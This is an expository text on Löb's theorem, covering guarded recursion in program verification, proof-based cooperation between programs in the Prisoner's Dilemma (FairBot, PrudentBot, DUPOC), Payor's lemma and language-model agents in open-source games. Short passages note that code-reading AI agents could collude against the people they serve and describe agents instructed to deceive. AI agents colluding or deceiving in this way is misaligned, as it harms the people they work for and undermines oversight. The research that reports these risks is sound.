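Löb's theorem can also be used as a method of proof. To prove P, it is enough to prove that P follows from □P. FairBot's cooperation with its copy depends on this method, but its simplest use is in checking recursive programs, where "later" replaces "provable".

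▷P means that P holds one computation step later. Löb's rule for this operator is that if ▷P implies P, then P. According to Clouston and Goré's *Sequent Calculus in the Topos of Trees* (2015), Nakano introduced the operator in 2000 and cited provability logic as the inspiration. The operator is now part of Iris, a framework for proving that concurrent programs behave correctly.

Take the following program as an example.

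```
f(n):
    if n = 1, return 1
    if n is even, return f(n/2)
    otherwise, return f(3n + 1)
```

Let P be the claim that, for every positive integer n, f(n) never crashes and returns 1 if it returns at all. Ordinary induction on n doesn't work here because f(3) calls f(10), but Löb's rule gives a short proof.

1. Assume ▷P, and let n be any positive whole number.
2. Calling f(n) takes one step, to enter the body of the function. After that step the assumption ▷P gives P.
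3. If n = 1, the program returns 1.
4. If n is even, n/2 is a positive whole number, so by P the call f(n/2) never crashes and can return only 1. The program returns the same value.
5. If n is odd and greater than 1, the same argument applies to 3n + 1.
6. So ▷P implies P, and by Löb's rule P holds.

Without the step in line 2, the rule would be "if P implies P, then P", which proves everything. The proof does not show that f(n) ever returns. For a program that only calls itself forever, the rule proves that any value it returns is 7, which is true because it never returns one.

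The rule can be proved sound by induction on k, the number of steps for which P is claimed to hold. For the program above, P holds for k steps if no call f(n) crashes or returns a wrong value within k steps. *Lecture 7* (Birkedal, 2017), a lecture on Iris, defines ▷P to hold automatically for 0 steps, and for k + 1 steps when P holds for k. If ▷P implies P, then P holds for 0 steps, so ▷P holds for 1 step, so P does too, and so on for every k. *Circular lists in Iris ∗ deduction rules of ▷* (Bergwerf, 2022) describes the method as showing that a program that is safe for k steps is safe for k + 1.

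The number of remaining steps has to reach zero, just as the chain of weaker systems has to reach PA. This endpoint is the problem for the agents, but it is the base case of the induction for programs.

The rule also applies to programs that get their recursion from a fixed-point combinator, like the expression WW in the lambda calculus. Birkedal uses it to derive a general proof rule for Turing's fixed-point combinator. Nakano's version connects the two more closely by making Löb's rule the type of the combinator, which specifies its input and output. Clouston and Goré illustrate this with an infinite list of zeros, defined by zeros = 0 : zeros, where the colon puts an item at the front of a list. The type system makes the rest of the list available only one step later. The function that puts a 0 in front therefore turns a list available later into a list available now, and the combinator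 turns that function into the infinite list. A definition such as zeros = zeros, which never produces an item, does not give the combinator such a function.

*Classifying topoi in synthetic guarded domain theory* (2022) proves more generally that a "later" operator that meets one technical condition supports recursive definitions of this kind if and only if it supports Löb's rule.

### The same proof with a different operator

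The proof of Löb's theorem still works when every □ in the ten-line table is replaced with ▷. Distribution still holds, and the principle that P implies ▷P gives both necessitation and internal necessitation. Defining the sentence L, now equivalent to ▷L → P, no longer requires code numbers. *First steps in synthetic guarded domain theory* (2012) explains that a recursive definition is sound if every reference to itself comes after a ▷, because its value for n + 1 steps then depends only on its value for n steps.

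The Iris source code change *Derive löb induction from later introduction*, hosted by the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, derives the rule by following this standard proof of Löb's theorem. An earlier version of the code used induction on the number of steps instead. Ralf Jung made the corresponding change to the documentation, *base-logic.tex*, in June 2019.

The limit carries over too, because if ▷P implied P for every P, Löb's rule could be used to prove every claim about every program. A verifier can therefore drop the ▷ only when the program has taken a step, as in line 2 of the example.

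"Later" and "provable" still differ. A claim that holds for k steps also holds for fewer, so P always implies ▷P. P does not always imply □P, because a true sentence of arithmetic may have no proof. Löb's rule is also stronger for "later". Clouston and Goré contrast the provability version, □(□P → P) → □P, with the version for programs, (▷P → P) → P. If PA is consistent, the stronger version is false with □ in place of ▷ and 0 = 1 as P, since PA does not prove 0 = 1, which makes □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 true even though 0 = 1 is false.

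With the stronger version, the logic of "later" cannot include the classical law that every claim is either true or false. Suppose it did, and suppose ▷P were false for some P. Then ▷P → P would hold trivially, so P would follow by Löb's rule, and therefore ▷P, a contradiction. Every ▷P would then be true, and the operator would be useless. Clouston and Goré instead give each claim a truth value that records how many steps it holds for, possibly infinitely many. A negation holds at a given step only if the claim fails at that step and at every earlier one. So if a claim holds for three steps and fails at the fourth, neither the claim nor its negation holds at the fourth step.

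## Programs that cooperate by proving things about each other

Löb's theorem makes it hard for an agent to rely on another agent's proofs, but it also lets two programs that read each other's source code cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, imagined a tournament of such programs. Howard's program compares the opponent's code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise. It doesn't need to predict the opponent's move by simulation. If two programs simulated each other, each simulation would contain another, and neither would ever choose a move. The program obtains its own code with the same trick as the self-printing line of Python, a template followed by a quoted copy of the template.

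Suppose five copies of Howard's program and five programs that always defect each play all the others once, with the payoffs used here. Each copy scores 13, getting 2 points against each of the other four copies and 1 against each defector. Each defector scores 9.

Preston McAfee had found the same program in 1984, and Tennenholtz (2004) found it again in *Program Equilibrium*. Barasz and his co-authors later named it CliqueBot. Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a set of programs where no player gains by submitting a different one. Two CliqueBots meet this definition because if one player submits anything else, the other player's CliqueBot defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1 instead of 2.

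The same threat can enforce many other outcomes. Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player at least the amount the others could limit that player to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that amount is 1. In an interview, *49 – Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld gives the example of one player who always cooperates and another who cooperates 60% of the time. With the payoffs used here, they average 1.2 and 2.4. The first player does worse than under mutual cooperation, but would get at most 1 by submitting a different program.

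CliqueBot is also very fragile. Howard pointed out that a few extra spaces in one copy would make two otherwise identical programs defect against each other. Howard wrote his version in BASIC, while McAfee's was a formula of recursion theory, so the two would have defected against each other, as LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues note in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*. A programmer could add a list of acceptable opponents, and Nakayama generalised Howard's program to recognise similar programs too. But in both cases someone has to decide in advance which programs to cooperate with.

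### FairBot

FairBot cooperates with an opponent if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and defects otherwise. Its definition refers to its own code, which the diagonal lemma allows. Vladimir Slepnev first proved, in an unpublished draft, that FairBot cooperates with itself.

Mutual cooperation is surprising because each FairBot seems to need the other to cooperate first. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, note that one might expect the required proof to contain an infinite regress, with FairBot proving that FairBot proves, and so on. Mutual defection also looks consistent, since two FairBots that found no proof of the other's cooperation would both defect, as their code prescribes.

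Löb's theorem rules this out. Take two FairBots with different source code. Let A be the sentence "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and B the sentence "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁", and write ∧ for "and".

| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □B → A | Code of FairBot₁ |
| 2 | □A → B | Code of FairBot₂ |
| 3 | (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B) | Lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B) | A proof of A ∧ B is easy to extend to a proof of A or of B |
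| 5 | □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B) | Lines 3 and 4 |
| 6 | A ∧ B | **Löb's theorem**, applied to line 5 |

PA therefore proves both A and B, so each FairBot finds the proof it is searching for and cooperates. The regress never starts because each program only searches for a finite proof and doesn't run the other program. The table and the proof of Löb's theorem together show how to write such a proof.

Line 5 has the form □P → P, and PA can prove a statement of this form only if it can also prove P. Here line 5 follows from the programs' code, because a proof that both cooperate would cause both to cooperate. Filan compares this to a self-fulfilling prophecy. Oesterheld adds in the same interview that the argument works for any pair of actions. If each program instead defects when it can prove that its opponent defects, and cooperates otherwise, the same six lines prove mutual defection.

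The proof depends on what the programs do, not how they are written, so a FairBot in BASIC cooperates with one in any other language. The two can even search for proofs in different formal systems. In an example from Barasz and colleagues, one FairBot uses PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent" and the other uses PA plus "PA is inconsistent". These systems contradict each other, but both include PA, which is enough for the proof. Duclaux and colleagues have since used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to verify proof-based cooperation between programs that search only up to a fixed proof length.

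FairBot is also unexploitable: it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates, and if PA is sound, the opponent then does cooperate. FairBot's opponent can therefore never get 3. The best available payoff is 2, for mutual cooperation, so two FairBots form a program equilibrium.

This guarantee depends on the formal system being sound. Consider an opponent that cooperates if PA proves 0 = 1 and defects otherwise. If PA is consistent, this opponent always defects. But a FairBot that uses PA plus "PA is inconsistent" can prove that the opponent cooperates, so it cooperates and gets 0.

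PA cannot prove in general that FairBot is unexploitable. Let P be the sentence "X cooperates with FairBot". By FairBot's definition, the claim "if FairBot cooperates with X, then X cooperates with FairBot" is equivalent to □P → P. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove this only if it can prove P. A player who relies on FairBot against every opponent therefore has to assume from outside PA that PA is sound. FairBot doesn't need this assumption, because its code makes it cooperate whenever it finds a proof of P.

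### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates. It gets 2 from this match when it could have had 3 by defecting.

Barasz and colleagues think that anyone who sees this as a virtue is treating programs too much like people. They describe someone with a cold who can stay at home or go out and infect friends. The virus could mutate into a form that puts its host in hospital, but this is very unlikely. With suitable payoffs, the situation is a Prisoner's Dilemma against a CooperateBot, and few people would infect their friends to repay the virus for not making them sicker. They concede that the case would be different if the virus could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly.

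Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates with an opponent X only if both of the following hold.

1. PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
2. PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. CooperateBot fails the second check because it cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets 3.

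The second check needs the stronger system because PA cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects exactly when PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so it would be inconsistent if it also proved that DefectBot cooperates. "FairBot defects against DefectBot" is therefore equivalent to the consistency of PA. PA cannot prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second theorem, but PA+1 has the consistency of PA as an axiom. The same reasoning applies to PrudentBot's own match against DefectBot, so a PrudentBot that used PA for both checks would defect against its own copy.

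PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot, and PA can verify that this proof exists. PA therefore proves that FairBot passes the second check, so only the first remains. The two programs then satisfy the equivalents of lines 1 and 2 in the proof above, and the remaining lines show that they cooperate. PrudentBot cooperates with a copy of itself for the same reason.

The following table gives the payoff to the program in each row when it plays the program in each column.

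| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Among these five opponents, PrudentBot does at least as well as every other program except when CliqueBot meets its own copy.

PrudentBot has to check how its opponent treats a third program. Suppose a program instead bases its move only on what PA can prove about the opponent's move against it, and PA proves that this program cooperates with FairBot. PA can then also prove that FairBot cooperates in return. But PA also proves that CooperateBot cooperates with the program, so the program can't distinguish the two and must cooperate with both.

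### Calculating the moves of modal agents

FairBot and PrudentBot are both modal agents. A modal agent's move depends only on whether certain statements are provable about how its opponent plays against it and against simpler modal agents. Barasz and colleagues show that a modal agent treats two opponents alike if PA proves that they always behave alike. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because a few extra spaces in an opponent's code can change CliqueBot's move.

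An algorithm can always work out the moves in a match between two modal agents, even though no algorithm can decide in general whether a sentence has a proof in PA. This is possible because the two agents' definitions have exactly one joint solution. If two programs copied each other's moves, they would satisfy "A if and only if B", which holds whether both cooperate or both defect. Two FairBots instead satisfy "A if and only if □B" and "B if and only if □A". A fixed-point theorem of provability logic guarantees a unique solution whenever each definition mentions moves only inside boxes.

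One can find the solution in stages, numbered from 0. At each stage, □P counts as true if P was true at every earlier stage. Stage 0 has no earlier stages, so every □P is true there, as it would be if PA were inconsistent and proved everything. Mennen (2017) explains in *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* that once □P becomes false, it stays false. An agent's formula contains only finitely many boxes, so its move can change only finitely many times. The agent actually makes the move it settles on.

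| Move of the first program | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | All later stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| FairBot against DefectBot | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |

Against DefectBot, FairBot cooperates at stage 0 only because everything counts as provable there. From stage 1 on, it can no longer prove that DefectBot cooperates, so it defects. PrudentBot takes one stage longer to start defecting against CooperateBot because its second check uses PA+1. LaVictoire and colleagues wrote a program that efficiently calculates the outcomes of these matches.

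### No program is best against every opponent

For any program X, one can write an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with everyone else. X gets at most 1 against this opponent, while a program that always defects gets 3. So no program does best against every opponent. Howard reached a similar conclusion about programs that simulate their opponents for a limited number of steps. A program with a higher limit can always predict one with a lower limit, so there is no "godlike program superior to all others".

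Restricting the contest to modal agents does not solve the problem. Barasz and colleagues define TrollBot, which cooperates with X only if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. FairBot and PrudentBot both score 1 against TrollBot, while CooperateBot scores 2. More generally, if two modal agents behave differently against some modal opponent, some modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second.

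Considering only modal agents can also hide a program's weakness. JustBot cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. Against modal agents it behaves exactly like FairBot, so no modal agent can exploit it. But a program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact code would defect against JustBot while JustBot cooperates, and so get 3.

Another difficulty is that some opponents can cooperate but defect in the early stages of the calculation by stages. For each number K, Barasz and colleagues define a program called WaitFairBot. Let PA+2 be PA+1 with the added axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on up to PA+K. WaitFairBot cooperates if PA+K is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates. It defects from stage 0 to stage K whatever its opponent does, so during those stages it is indistinguishable from DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues state, with only a sketch of the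 proof, that every modal agent that defects against DefectBot also defects against WaitFairBot once K is large enough.

FairBot fails for every K. WaitFairBot cooperates only if PA+K is consistent, which implies that PA is consistent. If PA proved that WaitFairBot cooperates, it would therefore prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

Barasz and colleagues still consider PrudentBot good enough for the modal agents one might expect to meet, since nobody has much reason to write TrollBot or JustBot, but they have no formal criterion for this judgment. Other games may have no stable choice of modal agent. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two moves match and the other wins if they differ. Mennen proves that for any finite set of modal agents for one player, the other player has a modal agent that beats them all, and concludes that the game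 has no equilibrium among modal agents, even if the players choose their agents at random.

### FairBot and the three tests

FairBot passes the first test for reuse because the limit on self-trust and the proof of cooperation both use Löb's theorem, in opposite directions. An agent that cannot prove P cannot prove □P → P either, so it cannot rely on a successor whose proofs it has not seen. The two FairBots start with a proof of □P → P, which their source code supplies, and the theorem gives them a proof of P. PA's inability to trust its own proofs and the FairBots' proof of cooperation both depend on the self-referring sentence L used to prove the theorem.

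Proof-based cooperation doesn't always need Löb's theorem. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) discusses a program by Critch, Dennis and Russell that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Against an exact copy, both halves of this sentence describe the same move, so the proof is trivial. PrudentBot's code is quite different, so the two halves are no longer the same, and Oesterheld uses Löb's theorem to show that the program cooperates with PrudentBot.

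FairBot also passes the second test. PA still cannot prove its own soundness, and FairBot drops no premise of Löb's theorem. Line 5 is a single sentence of the form □P → P with its own proof, whereas self-trust would require PA to prove every sentence of that form. A different negative result does not apply to FairBot, namely that mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. That result assumes that neither player can see how the other decides, and both FairBot and CliqueBot depend on dropping this assumption.

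As for the third test, both players want the outcome, since each gets 2 instead of 1, but other people may not. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, warns that AI agents that can read each other's code could also collude against the people they are supposed to serve.

Filan guesses that researchers noticed Löb's theorem through work on the Löbian obstacle before anyone applied it to cooperation, though he has not heard this from any of the authors. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did work on both problems, but Slepnev produced the original proof of cooperation.

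### Possible in principle

Barasz and colleagues ask whether their theorems imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. They answer, "In a word, no, not yet." They think the theorems show that a better approach to such decisions is possible, but not that it is practical. They point to two artificial features of the setting: a perfectly reliable exchange of source code, and computations that may be intractably long.

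FairBot as defined above is not a program in the usual sense, because its search through all possible proofs never ends if no suitable proof exists. Critch showed that a version with a limit on proof length also cooperates with its copy if the limit is high enough.

Tournament results have not been very encouraging. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) reports that programs in a 2013 tournament could read each other's code, but analyzing it proved so fragile that the top finishers ignored it. Filan took part in a later tournament in which many programs simply searched the opponent's code for a string that promised cooperation.

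In the interview, Oesterheld says he likes the proof-based approach but questions how many real programs one can prove anything about. Filan treats the proofs as a stand-in for well-founded beliefs agents might have about each other and does not know whether anything like Löb's theorem holds for such beliefs.

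## Proof-based cooperation with limited computation

Limiting proofs to k characters makes FairBot's search finite, but the search might end before finding a proof, and Löb's theorem does not bound the proof's length. Critch therefore proved a version of the theorem that accounts for proof length.

Let □ₖP mean "P has a proof of at most k characters". Replacing □ with □ₖ in Löb's theorem, for one fixed k, gives a false statement. Only finitely many texts have at most k characters, so PA can prove, case by case, that none of them is a proof of 0 = 1. It therefore proves □ₖ(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 without proving 0 = 1. PA can do this for each k separately, but not for all k in one proof, because that would prove its own consistency. This is why Critch's theorem requires a single proof that covers every k.

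**Theorem (parametric bounded Löb).** Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. If PA ⊢ "for all k, □ₙp(k) → p(k), where n = f(k)", then there is a number K such that PA ⊢ "for all k > K, p(k)".

Suppose one proof shows, for every k, that p(k) holds if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters. Then PA proves p(k) for all large enough k.

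The condition on f depends on E(n), the number of characters PA needs to verify a proof of n characters. For every constant c, f(k) must eventually exceed any fixed multiple of E(c × log k). The logarithm appears because writing the number k takes about log₂ k binary digits. With a budget below that, no proof of p(k) would fit, and PA could verify the theorem's premise even for false statements. Critch expects E(n) to be roughly proportional to n in practical proof checkers. In that case f only has to outgrow log k, which f(k) = k easily does.

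The proof follows the ten lines of Löb's theorem while counting characters.

1. Choose a budget g(k) that is much larger than log k but small enough that E(g(k)) is much smaller than f(k). The diagonal lemma supplies a statement L(k) equivalent to "if L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)".
2. Suppose L(k) has such a proof. PA can verify it in E(g(k)) characters. Combining the proof with its verification gives a proof of p(k), which is shorter than f(k) characters once k is large.
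3. By the theorem's premise, p(k) follows. This establishes L(k) for all large k, in one proof of fixed length.
4. To get a proof of L(k) for a particular k, one adds a few lines that write out k. They take about log k characters, so for large k the whole proof fits within g(k). By the choice of L(k), p(k) follows.

### DUPOC and CUPOD

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) applies the theorem to two programs. DUPOC(k), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is a version of FairBot that limits the length of proofs it considers. It cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. CUPOD(k), short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", defects if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent defects against it, and cooperates otherwise.

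With large proof budgets, two CUPODs defect against each other and two DUPOCs cooperate. With small budgets the outcomes are reversed, because no proof fits within the budget and each program makes its default move. The large-budget result is surprising because CUPOD looks like the friendlier program. If the formal system is sound, CUPOD never defects against an opponent that cooperates, whereas DUPOC only guarantees that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects.

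| | Default move | Against a copy, small k | Against a copy, large k |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUPOC(k) | Defect | Both defect | Both cooperate |
| CUPOD(k) | Cooperate | Both cooperate | Both defect |

For DUPOC, let p(k) be "DUPOC(k) cooperates with its copy". If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, DUPOC(k) finds it and cooperates, so □ₖp(k) → p(k) holds for every k. The theorem with f(k) = k then implies p(k) for all large k. The proof for CUPOD is the same, with "defects" in place of "cooperates". In both cases, the programs reach the outcome that their code produces on finding a proof of it, whether or not the players want that outcome.

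Most experts wrongly expect two DUPOCs to defect against each other. In talks to a total of about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, Critch and colleagues asked what the two programs would do and gave the audience about five minutes to discuss it in small groups. Around 95% answered that the searches would run out and the programs would defect. The poll was informal, but Critch had earlier put the same question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and none gave the right answer for a valid reason. The usual mistake is to expect an infinite regress.

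The two budgets can differ. Critch proves that any two programs cooperate if each cooperates whenever it can find a proof that the other will, provided that their budgets are large enough and their search limits grow with the length of the opponent's code.

Critch and colleagues also describe a probabilistic version. It looks for a proof that the opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and if it finds one, it cooperates with probability q. For large budgets, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or q² if their random choices are independent. At q = 0.9 these are 80% and 81%. The programs still need a strict proof of the statement about the opponent's probability of cooperating.

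### DUPOC against CUPOD

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when a DUPOC meets a CUPOD, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, but they left the question open. The conjecture would follow if the two programs were exact mirror images, because they would then make opposite moves, and DUPOC never cooperates with a defector. The symmetry is not exact, because swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in the programs' code does not swap the two words inside the formal system they use. A proof about one move might therefore be longer than the corresponding proof about the other.

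In November 2026 Duclaux and colleagues settled the question by building a formal system with the missing symmetry. They added two constants to PA, one for each move, and an axiom stating that one of them is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. Swapping the constants throughout a proof then gives another valid proof of exactly the same length. A plain code number for a program would stay the same under the swap, so they wrote each program's number as an expression containing the two constants, and the swap turns DUPOC's number into CUPOD's.

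Suppose that DUPOC(k) makes move a against CUPOD(k), which makes move b. Swapping cooperation and defection everywhere turns each program into the other, so in the swapped match CUPOD makes the opposite of a and DUPOC makes the opposite of b. But this is the original match with the players listed in the other order, so b is the opposite of a. Exactly one program cooperates, and it cannot be DUPOC, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates for every budget k. The argument relies on the symmetry of this particular system, so it does not automatically carry over to others.

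Duclaux and colleagues checked all their results in Lean. Language-model agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines over about two months, while the researchers supplied the definitions and the statements to prove. About 96,000 lines prove one fact that Critch had assumed, namely that PA can verify its own proofs with proofs of limited length. The Lean proof bounds E(n) by a polynomial of degree 16 instead of a multiple of n. That is enough for the theorem, since k eventually exceeds any power of log k, but k overtakes (log₂ k)¹⁶ only at about 3 × 10³². The proof therefore does not show that DUPOCs would cooperate with budgets a real computer could search.

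The formalization also corrected a mistake about DIMCID, a program defined by Critch and colleagues that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". They state that it cooperates with CooperateBot, but Duclaux and colleagues prove that, with a large budget, it defects against everyone. Let P be "DIMCID defects". A proof of P is easy to extend to a proof of "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects", because the "if" part is then false. DIMCID would find this longer proof and defect. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and by the bounded theorem it follows that P is true. This argument doesn't depend on what the opponent does, so it applies even to CooperateBot.

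The formalization settles 69 of the 78 possible pairings among twelve programs. In the other nine, one program has to prove that another program's search fails, and nobody knows whether such a proof fits within the same limit. The answer depends on an open problem about proof length, which is whether a system can prove, in about n symbols, that it has no contradiction of length n.

The same problem affects PrudentBot, which originally relied on PA+1 for such proofs. A version with a budget exists, but whether it cooperates with a copy of itself or with DUPOC depends on the answer to the open problem.

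### When programs know only part of the opponent's code

Real programs and organisations rarely see one another's complete workings, so Duclaux and colleagues also study programs that receive only a probability distribution over the opponent's possible programs. They first identify a case in which this information is useless because it reveals nothing about what the opponent will do. Suppose that each player can always replace a program with another that looks the same to the opponent but makes a different move. If neither player randomizes over programs, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection.

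The experiments use eight programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD, CooperateBot and DefectBot. Each program scores 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it scores 3 and its opponent scores −1.

- **Transparency** is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the program's information removes, from 0 (it learns nothing) to 1 (it knows the exact program). At intermediate levels, a program may confuse its opponent with similar ones. One set of experiments measures similarity by the programs' moves, another by the structure of their code.
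- **Caution** is the probability a program requires before it cooperates. At a caution of 0.8, it cooperates only if it is at least 80% likely to be facing a program with which it would cooperate under full transparency.

For each combination, Duclaux and colleagues computed the equilibria and simulated populations in which programs that earned more than average became more common. With full transparency, all 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended in full cooperation. Every final population included DUPOC, usually alongside CooperateBot and a program that cooperates if its opponent would cooperate with CooperateBot.

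Cooperation appeared abruptly as partial transparency increased. With a caution of 0.8 and similarity measured by moves, every equilibrium at transparency 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. With a caution of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 when similarity was measured by moves and 0.07 when it was measured by code. Programs that required certainty cooperated only under full transparency.

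The sharp threshold is less certain than the general trend. Two of the pairings among the eight programs depend on the open problem, and the figures above assume that the proof doesn't fit in the budget. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold. The results may also differ for other collections of programs.

Duclaux and colleagues warn that cooperation between AI systems may be unwanted, since it can take the form of collusion.

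### Payor's lemma

The proof of Löb's theorem needs the artificial sentence L, which has nothing to do with the game. James Payor found a way for programs to cooperate without L.

**Lemma (Payor).** If PA ⊢ □(□P → P) → P, then PA ⊢ P.

| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P → (□P → P) | A true sentence follows from anything |
| 2 | □P → □(□P → P) | Necessitation and distribution on line 1 |
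| 3 | □(□P → P) → P | Assumption |
| 4 | □P → P | Lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □(□P → P) | Necessitation on line 4 |
| 6 | P | Lines 3 and 5 |

The proof of Payor's lemma uses neither the diagonal lemma nor internal necessitation. A proof of cooperation that starts by proving Löb's theorem takes about 18 lines of logic, while one based on Payor's lemma takes about six.

Payor's lemma doesn't apply directly to FairBot, because FairBot's code supplies only line 4, and getting from line 4 to line 6 without line 3 is what Löb's theorem does. To use the lemma, the programs need a different rule. Suppose three programs are deciding whether to join a common project, and let E be "all three cooperate". Each program cooperates if PA proves □E → E, that is, "if it is provable that everyone cooperates, then everyone cooperates". The three programs' code gives □(□E → E) → E, and by the lemma PA proves E. The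 self-reference is now in the programs instead of in L, since each program's rule mentions a group that includes the program itself.

Showing that these programs are unexploitable still requires Löb's theorem. If one of them cooperates, then PA proves □E → E, so by Löb's theorem PA proves E, and if PA is sound, all three cooperate. Without Löb's theorem, we would know only that □E → E is true. If PA is sound, the corresponding implication is true for every sentence, so □E → E is true even when another member of the group defects.

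Adding budgets can undermine this guarantee. If a member of the group always defects, E is false, and for any fixed j PA can prove that E has no proof of at most j characters. PA can then also prove □ⱼE → E. A program that relies on □ⱼE → E will cooperate with the defector if this proof fits in its budget, so the two limits must be set so that no such proof fits. DUPOC does not have this problem, because it searches directly for a proof of cooperation.

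*Comparing Payor & Löb* argues that the lemma may matter more for uncertain reasoners, because Löb's theorem has no direct counterpart for probabilities. In PA, a proof of □P → P always comes with a proof of P. An uncertain reasoner, however, can trust their own judgement about P without believing P. Even if they think P is almost certainly false, they can be nearly sure that "if I am confident of P, then P is true", because they are not confident of P.

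Payor's six-line proof carries over more easily. Here □P means "the reasoner gives P a probability of at least 90%". The proof needs only two facts about the reasoner, both provable in PA. The reasoner must give proved sentences probability 1, which justifies line 5. If P provably implies Q, the reasoner must also give Q at least as high a probability as P, which justifies line 2. The proof of Löb's theorem also applies distribution to an implication that has no proof of its own. That step can fail here, because 90% confidence in both A → B and A guarantees only 80% confidence in B. Löb's proof also needs internal necessitation, which would require the reasoner to be confident about its own confidence.

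So a probabilistic form of the lemma holds under these two conditions, but that does not give a general method for making decisions with it. The three programs above follow a fixed rule for a game in which everyone already knows which move counts as cooperation. *Comparing Payor & Löb* looks for a general procedure that would find good outcomes to aim for, but does not arrive at such a procedure for the probabilistic case.

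### Simulation with random stopping

Programs can also cooperate without proving anything, by simulating the opponent and copying its move. But two programs that always did this would simulate each other forever. In 2019 Oesterheld proposed a program that avoids this by cooperating immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

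When two copies meet, each simulation starts another until one happens to stop. With ε = 0.05, this takes 20 runs on average. The last run cooperates, and every earlier one copies it, so both players always cooperate. As in Ben-Or's consensus protocol, it is possible for the process to never end, but this has probability zero.

With the payoffs used for FairBot, nobody gains by submitting a different program. If an opponent cooperates with probability p, Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p, so the opponent's average payoff is 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p. As long as ε is below ½, this is highest at p = 1, where it equals 2. However, the program can be exploited slightly. With ε = 0.05, DefectBot averages 1.1 against it, while the program averages 0.95. Against DUPOC, DefectBot would get only 1.

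This approach does not use Löb's theorem. Its only self-reference is the program's access to its own code, which the recursion theorem provides. Oesterheld's 2022 note shows that his program and a proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other, so the two approaches are compatible.

Oesterheld argued that simulation takes less computation than searching for proofs. A search through all texts in alphabetical order takes time exponential in the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the order of the search makes no difference to their theorem. If both DUPOCs checked a known proof of their cooperation first, they would finish in a fraction of a second. But someone would have to write that proof in advance, and its details depend on how both programs are written. Critch and colleagues leave open the problem of building DUPOCs that find their proofs on an ordinary computer. Duclaux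 and colleagues also established the programs' moves by proving theorems about them, without running such searches.

### Language models in open-source games

Language models can read and write code, so they can play these games without a formal system. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested how well models understand strategies written as programs. They asked models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs' names were hidden, and 84% when random strings replaced every name in the code. Current models would probably score well above these 2025 models.

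Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages. At each stage, each agent submitted a program that could read the other program's code, and the two programs played ten rounds of the game. Before writing its next program, an agent could study its opponent's previous one. Some agents had instructions to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive when it helped.

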